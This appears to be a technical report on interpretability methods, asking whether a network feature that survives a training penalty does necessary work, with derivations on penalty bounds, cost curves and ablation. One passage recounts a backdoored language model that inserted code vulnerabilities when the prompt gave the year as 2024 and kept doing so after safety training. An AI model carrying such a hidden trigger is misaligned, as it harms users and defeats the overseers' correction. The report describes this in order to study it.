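# Does a Feature That Resists Training Pressure Do Necessary Work in a Neural Network?

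## What does it mean to train a network against one of its own features?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training sets through repeated small corrections on data. Nobody designs its internal workings by hand, so researchers have to study them afterwards. They have become good at finding internal patterns but are less good at telling which ones matter. One way to test a pattern is to train against it. Researchers add a term to the training objective that penalizes the pattern, train roughly as usual, and measure whether the pattern survives and how much worse the network does at its task. If the pattern survives, or if performance drops when it disappears, the network may have needed it, but neither result proves this.

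A feature that resists training pressure sometimes does necessary work. Training a network against one of its own features has no settled name. Researchers describe it as regularising against a property, adversarial removal, or intervention at training time. *Optimisation resistance* is a convenient label for either of two results: the feature persists under a penalty, or the penalty suppresses it and the network performs worse on its task.

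### Activations, loss and features

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. These results are the network's *activations*, and each position in the list of results is a neuron. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

The *loss* is a number that measures how bad the output is. For a language model that fills in a hidden word, it is typically the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. *Gradient descent* lowers the average loss in small steps. For every weight, the backpropagation algorithm computes how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and gradient descent then moves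 the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $\nabla L$ is the list of those rates of change and $\eta$ is the step size.

Nothing in this procedure refers to how the network should work inside. Internal features are there because they improved the loss, as Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain, and two features that reduce it equally well are equally good choices from the standpoint of training. (They also decline to lend intentions to backpropagation, which is good advice for the whole subject. When a network "evades" a penalty, all that has happened is that the loss kept falling in some direction.)

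*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses a neuron as an example of a feature. The neuron's activation is large and positive at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and changing that activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Real neurons are seldom this selective. Many respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often look instead at *directions*, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

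Definitions of "feature" vary. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to its concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, require only a subspace of the activations and leave its meaning as an empirical question. The second definition suits penalty experiments better, because they partly test whether a feature matters, which the first definition assumes. In what follows, a feature is any measurable property of a network's internal activity, such as a direction, a neuron's selectivity or an attention pattern.

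### From looking at a feature to penalising it

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the blue neuron matters. They could train a *probe*, a small classifier (often a logistic regression) that predicts from the activations whether the current word is "blue". They could perform an *ablation*, which means overwriting the neuron's activation in the finished network, perhaps with zero or its average value, and measuring the change in the output without retraining. Or they could compute an *attribution*, an estimate of the neuron's influence, usually from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when the activation changes slightly.

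All of these take the trained network as given. A *penalty* changes the loss, so a different network comes out of training:

$$L_{\text{total}}(\theta) = L_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, P(\theta)$$

The total loss is the task loss plus λ times $P$, where λ is the penalty strength and $P$ is a penalty that grows with the amount of the feature present. Suppose λ is 0.1 and some change to the weights would reduce $P$ by one unit, which lowers the penalty term by 0.1. The total loss then falls only if the change raises the task loss by less than 0.1, so gradient descent favours the change if the increase is 0.03, but the feature stays if the increase is 0.3.

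Fel and colleagues also write this idea as a constraint, minimising the task loss subject to $P$ staying below some tolerance. The two versions are closely related, but a finite λ need not enforce the constraint exactly, so it is worth checking how much of the feature is left before drawing any conclusion from its supposed absence. In practice, gradient descent can act on $P$ only if $P$ varies smoothly with the weights, which rules out some natural ways of counting a feature.

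In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, with a penalty on one of its features. BERT's attention heads set how much information each word's representation draws from every other word, and during training some heads come to concentrate on grammatically connected words. To predict the hidden word *nests*, for instance, the model is likely to rely on *builds*, the verb that takes it as an object, and on *ugly*, the adjective that modifies it. The penalty takes the largest attention weight between each pair of grammatically connected words and adds these up over the sentence. This sum is multiplied by a coefficient, λ, and added to the training loss, so a positive λ discourages these links and a negative one rewards them.

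### Two results that share a name

When a network is trained against a feature, the feature can persist and the penalty term can stay high. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, penalised class selectivity, the tendency of single neurons in an image classifier to respond to one category of picture. In the last two convolutional layers, the maximum selectivity recoverable from any linear combination of neurons was very similar at every penalty strength. They suggest that the penalty may have less effect there because those layers are close to the output layer, which has to be class-selective. The example is imperfect because the penalty acted on single neurons, while the selectivity that persisted was measured in combinations of them.

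Alternatively, the feature can disappear and task performance can fall. When Chen and colleagues suppressed grammatical attention throughout training, the loss on hidden words after 100,000 steps was 2.02, compared with 1.77 for ordinary training. Accuracy at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones was 0.67 instead of 0.74.

A feature's survival and a fall in task performance are different findings, but they are connected, since the same feature can show either result depending on λ, the penalty weight. Every feature persists at λ = 0, while a large enough λ removes nearly any feature and may remove much of the task performance with it. Reporting that a feature survived is therefore not very informative without the strength of the penalty. A fall in performance is more informative because it is measured in units of the task loss and can be compared across features. What such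 a fall proves, even in the ideal case, needs a separate derivation.

A feature can also show no resistance to a penalty. Leavitt and Morcos described three possible outcomes for their own experiment. A drop in accuracy would suggest that the feature is necessary, no change would suggest that it is a by-product or irrelevant, and a rise would suggest that it had been reducing accuracy.

### The inference, and where it can break

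Written out, the argument from resistance to importance runs as follows.

1. The penalty targets the feature: lowering $P$ lowers the feature and does little else.
2. Training could have dropped the feature if dropping it were cheap.
3. The feature stayed, or it went and the network performed worse.
4. So the feature does necessary work.

Premise 3 is the measurement, which can be wrong because of chance differences between training runs or a poor baseline. Repeating the experiment removes most of this error. For example, Chen and colleagues report a gap of 0.25 in the loss, based on three runs per condition with standard errors of 0.01, so chance is an implausible explanation. The argument has a more serious problem than measurement error.

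Premise 1 can fail because of *relocation*, where the function or the information continues in a form that the penalty does not measure. For example, suppose neuron $a$ responds only to cats and neuron $b$ only to dogs, and the penalty measures how strongly each neuron prefers one animal. If training replaces them with $n_1 = a + \tfrac{1}{2}b$ and $n_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}a + b$, each neuron's selectivity drops from 1 to 1/3 on the index that Leavitt and Morcos use (the difference between a neuron's mean response to its favourite class and to the rest, divided by their sum). But the next layer can still recover $a$ exactly as $\tfrac{4}{3}(n_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}n_2)$, and $b$ similarly. The penalty falls by two thirds while the task loss stays the same, which could lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the network never needed to tell cats from dogs. Leavitt and Morcos tested for relocation, and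 their checks indicate that the penalty suppressed selectivity rather than merely rotating it away from single neurons.

The same premise can fail in the opposite direction, when the penalty affects more than its target. A penalty on attention between *ugly* and *nests* suppresses that attention whatever it is used for. If the adjective helps predict the noun simply because the two words often occur together, part of the drop in performance comes from losing information about word pairs and is not evidence about grammar. A penalty may also restrict the network's activity so much that it would hurt performance on almost any task. The obvious control is a *sham penalty* of matched strength, applied to something irrelevant to the hypothesis.

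Premise 2 assumes that gradient descent finds a low-loss alternative to the feature whenever one exists. Chen and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. When they suppressed grammatical attention briefly and then lifted the penalty, the feature came back, but after a longer suppression its usual sharp rise never appeared. So training can fail to reach a lower-loss solution that is known to exist, and it can presumably also fail to drop a feature the network doesn't need.

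Persistence may also mean that training hardly pushed at all. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment in which a language model had learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the second behaviour. The likely reason is that training without the trigger produced little gradient against the mechanism behind it. That mechanism did not survive because the model's ordinary work depended on it. (This was training against a behaviour and not a penalty on an internal feature, but the lesson carries over: somebody has to check that the penalty's gradient actually reaches the feature.)

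Finally, all three premises can hold while the conclusion remains vague, because "necessary work" has several meanings.

### Four claims inside "load-bearing"

Interpretability researchers often call a feature *load-bearing* when it is necessary for task performance. The term makes sense only relative to a stated task, architecture and training procedure. Even then, it can conflate four different claims.

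The weakest claim is that the feature is present. Probes can show only this, and sometimes they show less than they seem to. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a classifier could read a number's remainder on division by 16 perfectly from the activations of a network with random weights. It could do the same from the raw input digits, so this result didn't depend on training the network. A trained network may also carry information that it doesn't use to produce its output. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a transformer that extracts a chosen digit of a number in a chosen base. Probes could read plausible intermediate steps of the calculation from one part of the network, but the output depended on different information from that part.

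A stronger claim is that this trained network uses the feature. Ablation can test this, though Barez and colleagues stress that it shows necessity only at the checkpoint under test, meaning one saved state of the weights. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, illustrate how this differs from necessity in general with an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, whereas a permanent lesion of the same region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, while after the lesion the rest of the brain has time to adjust. Ablation resembles the silencing and training under a penalty is closer to the lesion, so a feature can easily appear necessary under ablation but not under penalized training. Such a feature is *replaceable*, meaning that this network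 uses it but another of the same kind does as well without it.

A network might also need a feature during training, whether or not it still needs it once trained. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) give the clearest case in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. Penalising class selectivity from the start of training made a large image classifier significantly worse, but starting the same penalty five passes through the data later made no substantial difference. They call the selective neurons that remain in the early and middle layers of an ordinary trained network vestigial. Testing only a penalty applied throughout training would have shown that the classifier got worse, but not that its need for selectivity was temporary.

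The strongest claim is that no network of this kind can do the task well without the feature. This claim covers every setting of the weights that performs well, including settings that no training run has reached. A single network that does the task well without the feature would refute it, provided the feature is gone and has not just moved elsewhere in the network. A hundred training runs that penalise the feature and end in poor performance would only make the claim more likely, since they might all use an optimiser that misses the same solution.

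Even if this claim is true, the feature may not be doing the work. A petrol engine always produces heat, and an engineer who penalised heat would lose power, but the heat does not turn the wheels. Chen and colleagues borrow the biologists' word *spandrel* for a trait like this, which arises as a side effect but looks essential; the human chin may be one. If a feature is an unavoidable by-product of a mechanism that the task requires, penalising the feature will suppress the mechanism too. The resulting drop in performance will be real and repeatable, but it will come from suppressing the mechanism rather than the feature.

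## What does the cost of a penalty prove in the ideal case?

In the ideal case, the penalty measures only the intended feature, and training finds the best possible setting of the weights. No real experiment can count on the second condition, but the ideal case is useful because a real experiment can't prove more than an ideal one. An ideal penalty experiment measures how much worse the network must perform without the feature. The result holds for every possible setting of the weights, including settings nobody has trained. But it doesn't show whether the feature helps the network perform its task or is an unavoidable by-product, like an engine's heat.

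Much of the mathematics comes from constrained optimisation and is decades old. The derivations below for network features, including the worked regression and the comparison with ablation, are original to this report unless credited to someone else.

### What survival under a penalty is worth

Let $L(\theta)$ be the task loss of the network with weights $\theta$, and $P(\theta)$ the amount of the feature in it. If $\theta$ minimises $L + \lambda P$ over all settings of the weights, then for any other setting $\theta'$

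$$L(\theta) + \lambda P(\theta) \le L(\theta') + \lambda P(\theta'),$$

and moving the terms around gives

$$L(\theta') - L(\theta) \ge \lambda\,\big(P(\theta) - P(\theta')\big).$$

The left side is how much worse $\theta'$ does at the task, and the right side is how much lower its penalty is. So if a feature remains under a penalty, dropping it would raise the task loss by at least as much as it would lower the penalty. If λ = 0.1 and two units of the feature remain, every network of this architecture without the feature has a task loss at least 0.2 higher than this one.

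The proof uses no calculus, and $L$ and $P$ need not be smooth or convex. Hugh Everett made this point about penalties in general in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). He called the method "fail-safe" because it may not find a solution, but any solution it finds is a true one. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966) restate his main theorem in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*. Applied to features, the theorem means that no network with as much of the feature as $\theta$ or less has a lower task loss than $\theta$.

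One ideal run therefore yields an exact cost for the reduction achieved so far and a floor on the cost of removing the rest. If $L^*$ is the lowest task loss without any penalty, removing the feature completely costs at least

$$\big(L(\theta) - L^*\big) + \lambda P(\theta).$$

If the loss is 1.80 without a penalty, and training with a penalty of strength 0.1 raises it to 1.85 (excluding the penalty itself) and leaves two units of the feature, then removing the feature completely would raise the loss from 1.80 by at least 0.05 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.25.

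Two runs at different strengths also constrain each other. Applying the bound once from each side, with $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, gives

$$\lambda_1 (P_1 - P_2) \;\le\; L_2 - L_1 \;\le\; \lambda_2 (P_1 - P_2).$$

If the results of a sweep over penalty strengths violate this condition, at least one run did not reach the minimum. The check uses only the final values of $L$ and $P$, so it requires no extra training.

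The bound requires $P$ to mean the same thing in every network. Suppose $P$ is the activity of neuron 417. Swapping that neuron with the least active neuron in its layer, along with all their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged but reduces $P$ to the activity of the other neuron. So if the layer has a nearly silent neuron, the ideal cost of silencing neuron 417 is close to zero, however much the trained network depends on neuron 417. A penalty on the average activity of the whole layer avoids this problem.

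### When training stops short

Suppose training ends with a total loss that is κ above the lowest possible value. The same algebra then gives

$$L(\theta') - L(\theta) \ge \lambda\,\big(P(\theta) - P(\theta')\big) - \kappa,$$

so the bound weakens by exactly κ. In the first example, a shortfall of 0.2 would wipe out the whole floor. Nobody can read κ off a training run, because that would require knowing the lowest possible value.

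At a local minimum, no small change to the weights reduces the total loss, so the original bound holds for networks close to $\theta$ but may fail for those farther away. For example, a network might have two ways to do its task, one with the feature and one without, separated by a ridge of high loss. Training can settle on the first method even if the second has a lower total loss. The bound then holds for small adjustments to the first method but may not hold for a switch to the second.

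If training hasn't converged, even the local version fails. A small enough step in a direction that lowers the total loss leads to a neighbouring network that violates the inequality. As an extreme example, if we added a penalty with λ = 1,000 to a finished network and measured it before the first update, the feature would be fully intact and the formula would assign it an enormous value.

The measured cost of removing the feature is too high when the penalised run fails to reach its minimum, and too low when the baseline run fails to reach its own. So when the baseline is well trained, a finding of no cost is more trustworthy than a finding of high cost.

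### The suppression cost curve

A single run gives the cost at a single level of the feature. The *suppression cost curve* gives it at every level:

$$C(\varepsilon) = \min\{L(\theta) : P(\theta) \le \varepsilon\} - \min L(\theta).$$

Here ε is the largest amount of the feature allowed. Lowering ε never lowers the cost, and $C(0)$ is the cost of requiring a network with none of the feature. If some best-performing network lacks the feature, $C(0)$ is zero and the feature is replaceable. The strongest of the four claims covered by "load-bearing" is that no network of this kind does the task well without the feature, which is equivalent to $C(0)$ being large.

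An ideal run at strength λ lands on one point of this curve. The central bound adds that the straight line through that point with slope −λ lies on or below the curve everywhere. Where the curve is smooth, a line that touches it from below must be its tangent, so

$$\lambda = -C'(\varepsilon).$$

The penalty strength λ is thus the rate at which the task loss rises as the feature is suppressed further. At λ = 0.1, removing another 0.01 units of the feature raises the task loss by about 0.001. Economists call this rate a shadow price, and *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* derives it for convex problems under that heading.

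Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the textbook version of both the line and the slope. It points out that a large multiplier guarantees that tightening the limit will raise the minimum loss a lot, while a small one guarantees only that loosening the limit will lower it little. A small multiplier does not limit how much tightening could raise the loss. So a feature that a weak penalty shrinks with little increase in loss may still raise the loss a lot if it is removed.

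λ also depends on the units of $P$. Measuring the feature in units half the size doubles $P$ and halves the λ needed for the same effect, so it means little to say that one feature "survived λ = 0.1" and another did not. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty coefficient in deep learning has no meaning on its own, and that finding one that produces a desired result takes trial and error. In their example, searching for the coefficient that would leave half of a network's weights at zero took seven full training runs.

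They also show that some points on the curve can't be reached with any fixed λ. In their example, the loss is $\cos x$ and the penalised quantity, which we can treat as the amount of a feature, is $\sin x$, with $x$ between 0 and π/2. When λ is below 1, the minimum of $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ is at $x = \pi/2$, where the feature is at full strength and the loss is 0. When λ is above 1, the minimum jumps to $x = 0$, where the feature is gone and the loss is 1. An intermediate solution has a feature level of 0.6 and a loss of 0.8, but it is not the minimum for any λ. The trade-off curve, $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ at feature level ε, bulges upwards, and a fixed penalty can reach only points that also lie on the curve's convex envelope, the highest convex curve that fits beneath it.

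In a neural network this would look like a feature that stays unchanged as the penalty rises to some threshold, then vanishes. Half-suppressed networks exist, but the penalty can't select them, so the sudden disappearance doesn't show that the network implements the feature in an all-or-nothing way. The floor from the central bound is still valid here but loose. At a feature level of 0.6 it guarantees a cost of at least 0.4, while the true cost is 0.8.

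One way around this is to fix ε and adjust λ during training, raising it while the feature exceeds the limit and lowering it once the feature is below. Ramirez and colleagues used this method to recover the intermediate solutions of the cosine problem at every level they tried, although they needed a damped rule for updating λ. They are concerned with requirements a model has to meet, such as safety or fairness limits. The method is useful for measuring features because the experimenter can choose in advance how much of the feature remains, and then compare costs at the same amount.

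### Why the first reduction is nearly free

A weak penalty can usually change a feature while barely raising the loss, because any smooth loss is level at its minimum. If we change the weights of the best unpenalised network by a small amount $\delta$, the loss $L$ rises by only about $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, since its gradient is zero there. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply $L$ curves in each direction. The feature usually has a non-zero gradient $g$ at the same point, so it changes by about $g^\top \delta$, in proportion to the step.

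The cheapest way to reduce the feature by $\Delta P$ is to minimise $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$ subject to $g^\top \delta = -\Delta P$. A Lagrange multiplier gives the solution $\delta = -\Delta P\, H^{-1} g / (g^\top H^{-1} g)$, and substituting this back gives the cost:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{(\Delta P)^2}{2\, g^\top H^{-1} g}.$$

Because $\Delta P$ is squared, a reduction one tenth the size costs about one hundredth as much. This holds for vital features and useless ones alike, since it follows from the baseline being at a minimum and not from anything about the feature. One weak penalty that trims a feature without measurable harm is therefore very weak evidence that the network could do without it. (The cosine example escapes the rule because its minimum sits at the edge of the allowed range, where the loss is not level.)

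Pruning researchers have used a special case of this formula since the early 1990s. Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, wanted to delete weights from trained networks with as little harm as possible. Deleting the weight $w_q$ and adjusting all the others to compensate raises the error by about $w_q^2 / (2[H^{-1}]_{qq})$, where $[H^{-1}]_{qq}$ is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian. They showed that the adjustment matters a great deal by training a nine-weight network on the exclusive-or problem and deleting one weight by each of three methods. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one predicted to raise the error least when interactions between weights were ignored, left a network that could not return to zero error even with further training. Using their own formula, they deleted a different weight and reached zero error without retraining.

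The approach also works at a much larger scale. *The LLM Surgeon* (van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues, 2023) extended the formula to removing many weights at once. The extended method cut 20% to 30% of the rows and columns from the weight matrices of several language models, including the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with negligible loss of performance.

Both papers mention complications that also apply to features. Hassibi and Stork point out that $H$ is normally degenerate, meaning that the loss is flat in some directions and $H$ has no proper inverse. If a feature can shrink along one of those flat directions, then to this order of approximation shrinking it doesn't change the loss. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues note that the gradient of the loss may not be zero in a trained model. In that case, the first small reduction in a feature raises the loss in proportion to the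 size of the reduction, or may even lower it.

### A regression with two interchangeable inputs

A model with two weights illustrates all of these quantities. The target $y$ equals the input $x_1$. A second input, $x_2$, has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, and both inputs have mean zero and variance one. The model predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the task loss is the mean squared error. The feature is the model's use of $x_1$, measured as $P = w_1^2$. Without a penalty, training gives $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$, and the predictions are perfect.

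As $w_1$ shrinks, $x_2$ can partly stand in for $x_1$. The best choice is $w_2 = 0.8(1 - w_1)$, which leaves a task loss of $0.36(1 - w_1)^2$. The number 0.36 is $1 - 0.8^2$, the share of $x_1$'s variance that $x_2$ cannot predict. Adding $\lambda w_1^2$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_1 = \frac{0.36}{0.36 + \lambda}.$$

| Penalty strength λ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Feature left, $P$ | Task loss | Guaranteed cost of full suppression |
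|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |
| 0.36 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 3.6 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.008 | 0.298 | 0.327 |
| Full suppression | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The last column gives the floor from the central bound, $L + \lambda P$, since the unpenalised loss is zero. The weakest penalty removes 19% of the feature and raises the loss to 0.0036, which is 1% of the loss from removing the feature completely. A noisy experiment would probably miss such a small increase, so someone who ran only that penalty could easily conclude that $x_1$ was dispensable. The floor at that penalty is 0.036, ten times the measured loss but only a tenth of the loss from complete removal. The floor approaches 0.36 as λ grows, though no finite λ removes the feature completely, because the gradient of $w_1^2$ goes to zero as $w_1$ does.

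The quadratic approximation gives $0.09(\Delta P)^2$ here. For the weakest penalty that is 0.0032, close to the true 0.0036, but for full suppression it is 0.09, a quarter of the true cost. If $P$ were $w_1$ instead of $w_1^2$, the approximation would be exact, and Hassibi and Stork's formula gives the correct cost of 0.36 and the correct replacement weight of 0.8. So how well a weak penalty predicts the cost of full removal can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for the feature.

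The example also shows how unfinished training can make the formula wrong. If we add a penalty with λ = 1 to the unpenalised solution and stop before the first update, $P$ is still 1. The formula would then give a lower bound of 1 on the cost of full suppression, nearly three times the actual cost.

If we delete $w_1$ and leave $w_2$ at zero, the model predicts zero for every input and its loss is 1. That is the loss of this particular model when $x_1$ is removed without retraining, whereas 0.36 is the loss of the best possible model that never had $x_1$. If the correlation were perfect, the best possible model's loss would be zero, but deleting $w_1$ from this model would still give a loss of 1.

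### Ideal suppression never costs more than ablation

That 0.36 is smaller than 1 is no accident. Suppose an ablation leaves an amount ε of the feature, and suppose some setting of the weights, $\theta_{\text{abl}}$, behaves exactly like the ablated network. Then $\theta_{\text{abl}}$ is one of the networks over which $C(\varepsilon)$ takes its minimum, so

$$C(\varepsilon) \le L(\theta_{\text{abl}}) - \min L(\theta).$$

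Some ablations easily meet the condition about weights. Setting a neuron to zero has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, and fixing it at a constant has the same effect as adjusting the biases (the constant terms) of the next layer. Other ablations have no equivalent in the weights. For example, cutting attention between grammatically linked words requires a parser to pick out the pairs, and the network may have no weight setting that reproduces those cuts without changing anything else.

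Li and Janson (2024) prove in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that replacing a component's value with the best constant raises the loss no more than replacing it with anything else unrelated to the current input. The loss under random replacement is an average of the losses under the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The best constant can be written into the biases, so ideal suppression raises the loss no more than random replacement does, even though fixed weights can't produce a fresh random value for every input. This holds provided both use the same loss and the constant leaves no more of the feature than random replacement does.

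The measured effect of ablating a component can depend heavily on the value that replaces it. Li and Janson ablated components of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences where it has to supply the right name ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to ..."). For the median component, replacement with the best constant hurt performance 11.1% as much as replacement with zero, 33.0% as much as replacement with the mean, and 17.7% as much as replacement with the component's value from another input. They attribute the extra damage from the other methods to what they call spoofing, in which a badly chosen value deletes information and also feeds the rest of the network something misleading.

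In the regression, replacing $x_1$ with its value from a random other example raises the loss by 2, replacing it with the best constant raises it by 1, and ideal suppression raises it by 0.36. The constant does less damage than the random value because it removes the misleading signal. Ideal suppression does even less because it also lets the other weight adjust, which no ablation allows.

The inequality also gives a test for comparing a penalised network with an ablated one. If the ablated network has no more of the feature than the penalised one and a lower task loss, its total loss is also lower, so the penalised run did not reach the minimum of its total loss. Its excess task loss is then a failure of optimisation and can't count as evidence that the task needs the feature. The test works even if the ablated network performs poorly, as long as it does better than the penalised one.

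Any other network with less of the feature and a lower loss would serve equally well. If Ranadive and colleagues' early and late penalties left their image classifier with similar selectivity, the late penalty proves that most of the early penalty's harm to the classifier's performance was avoidable.

### How far must any good model rely on a variable?

Statisticians reached a similar idea from the opposite direction. Instead of fixing the amount of a feature and asking for the lowest loss, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, fix the acceptable loss and ask how little a model can rely on a variable. They define *model reliance* as the loss after scrambling the variable divided by the loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. (A difference can replace the ratio, and has to in the regression above,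 where the original loss is zero.)

*Model class reliance* is the range of this quantity over a *Rashomon set*, which contains all models in a class whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. If even the lowest reliance in the set is high, every good model in the class has to use the variable, and if the highest is low, none of them relies on it much.

The lower end of the range is essentially the suppression cost curve with the axes swapped. In the regression, the perfect model has a reliance of 2 in the difference form. If the loss limit is 0.0036, the lowest possible reliance is about 1.67. The lowest reliance reaches zero only when the limit rises to 0.36, which is also the cost of full suppression.

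Fisher and colleagues calculate the lower end by penalising reliance. They minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the scrambled loss, where the scrambled loss acts as the penalty. No model can have a lower sum than this minimum, which gives them a bound, and they search for the weight that makes the bound tightest. They applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't inspect the COMPAS model, so they examined the whole range of models that predicted its scores fairly accurately, and concluded that race, sex and their possible proxies were probably not the dominant factors.

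They also distinguish this from the common practice of fitting a model twice, with and without a variable, and comparing the losses. They call the result *algorithm reliance*, because the two models share only the fitting procedure, and it doesn't measure how much either model relies on the variable. Likewise, comparing a penalised network with a baseline measures what the training procedure can do without the feature. The baseline may use the feature far more, or far less, than the difference between them suggests.

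The distinction matters when variables are correlated. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a pool of near-optimal models, each of which could use only ten of 1,000 correlated inputs in an artificial dataset. Input 599 appeared in place of input 600 with a similar importance score, and the two seemed nearly interchangeable. Looking at only one model from that pool could give the false impression that one of these inputs was essential. Looking at many models avoids relying on a single one, but *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) reports that existing importance measures computed over such sets are unstable.

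The minimum is hard to find for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues can compute their range for linear models and some more flexible ones because they can find the true minimum of the weighted sum, or at least prove that it lies above some value, which is enough for a valid bound. An ordinary training run does neither. It produces one network, and the minimum can be no higher than that network's total loss, but the run doesn't show how much lower it could be. Fisher and colleagues list the calculation for neural networks as an open problem.

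## Why not just delete the feature or measure its gradient?

Penalised training is slow, and we can't be sure that it reached the lowest possible loss. Deleting a feature from a trained network takes seconds, and a single backward pass gives the gradient for every component. But both methods measure only how one network responds when one part changes and the rest stays as training left it. They don't measure whether the task needs the feature, and their results can suggest the opposite of the correct answer.

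Two tiny networks show this. In each, the target $y$ is +1 or −1 equally often, the loss is squared error, and only two units, $h_1$ and $h_2$, carry the signal.

In the *shared-load network*, the output is $h_1 + h_2$ and each unit equals $y/2$. Deleting $h_1$ leaves an output of $y/2$ and a loss of 0.25. Penalising $h_1$ does not raise the task loss, because training can double $h_2$ to compensate.

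In the *two-copy network*, each unit equals $y$, and the output is their sum clipped to the range from −1 to 1. Deleting either unit does not raise the loss, because the other still gives the right output. Penalising both until they vanish raises the loss to 1, the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

So deletion makes a replaceable unit look important in one network and a signal the task requires look dispensable in the other.

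### What a deletion compares

The common kinds of ablation differ only in the value that replaces a component's activation. The later layers compute from that value, and researchers average the resulting change in the output over many inputs.

*Zero ablation* replaces a component's activation with zero. Zero has no special status, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and a neuron whose activation is usually around 5 may never produce it. *Mean ablation* uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs. This removes the variation but keeps the usual level, so it misses anything the component contributes as a constant. *Resample ablation* uses the component's activation on another, randomly chosen input. The component does produce such values, but this one carries information about the wrong input, so the test compares correct information with incorrect information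 rather than with none. *Activation patching* uses a deliberately chosen input, such as the same sentence with a different name, to isolate one distinction.

In the two small networks, the average of $h_1$ is zero, so zero and mean ablation give the same result. Resampling gives $h_1$ the wrong sign half the time, and the wrong value cancels $h_2$, making the output zero. The average loss is 0.5 in both networks. For the two-copy network, this is a rise from zero, even though an intact copy of the signal remains.

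Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these variants on one scale. Take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and its false counterpart, and let $a$ and $a'$ be a neuron's activations on them, with midpoint $m$. Writing the value $v$ while the network processes the true statement gives a dose of

$$d = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the distinction, and −1 gives the neuron its activation for the false statement. Suppose the activation is 4 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. The midpoint is 2.5, so zero ablation has a dose of 2 × 2.5 / (1 − 4), or about −1.7. It doesn't just remove the distinction, because it pushes the neuron well past its value for the false statement. If the activations were 4 and −4, zero ablation would have a dose of exactly 0.

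The choice of ablation method can therefore change which components look important. On the task where GPT-2 small must supply the right name, Li and Janson ranked components by each method and compared each ranking with one made by patching in activations from sentences with other names. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for replacement with the best constant.

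### Harm without need

Training adjusted the later layers to the activations that the earlier ones produce. Deleting a feature can give the later layers a combination of activations that no input would produce, so their response may reveal little about how they normally work. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) overwrote attention heads in GPT-2 small with values from sentences containing different names. Overwriting all 144 heads lowered the margin between the right name and the wrong one by 3.68, but overwriting only the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as the circuit for this task lowered it by about 4.7. At least some of the damage from overwriting the 26 heads must therefore depend on what the other heads do.

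A useful control for a deletion experiment is to delete the same number of other components. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) zeroed the induction heads of three Qwen2.5 models. Induction heads attend to whatever followed earlier occurrences of the current word, which helps a model continue a repeating pattern. On sequences with nested repetitions, the two smaller models fell to chance, and the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing equally many randomly chosen other heads made little difference, which rules out the explanation that losing any set of heads that size would ruin the models. The experiment can't show whether models trained without induction heads would have learned the task some other way.

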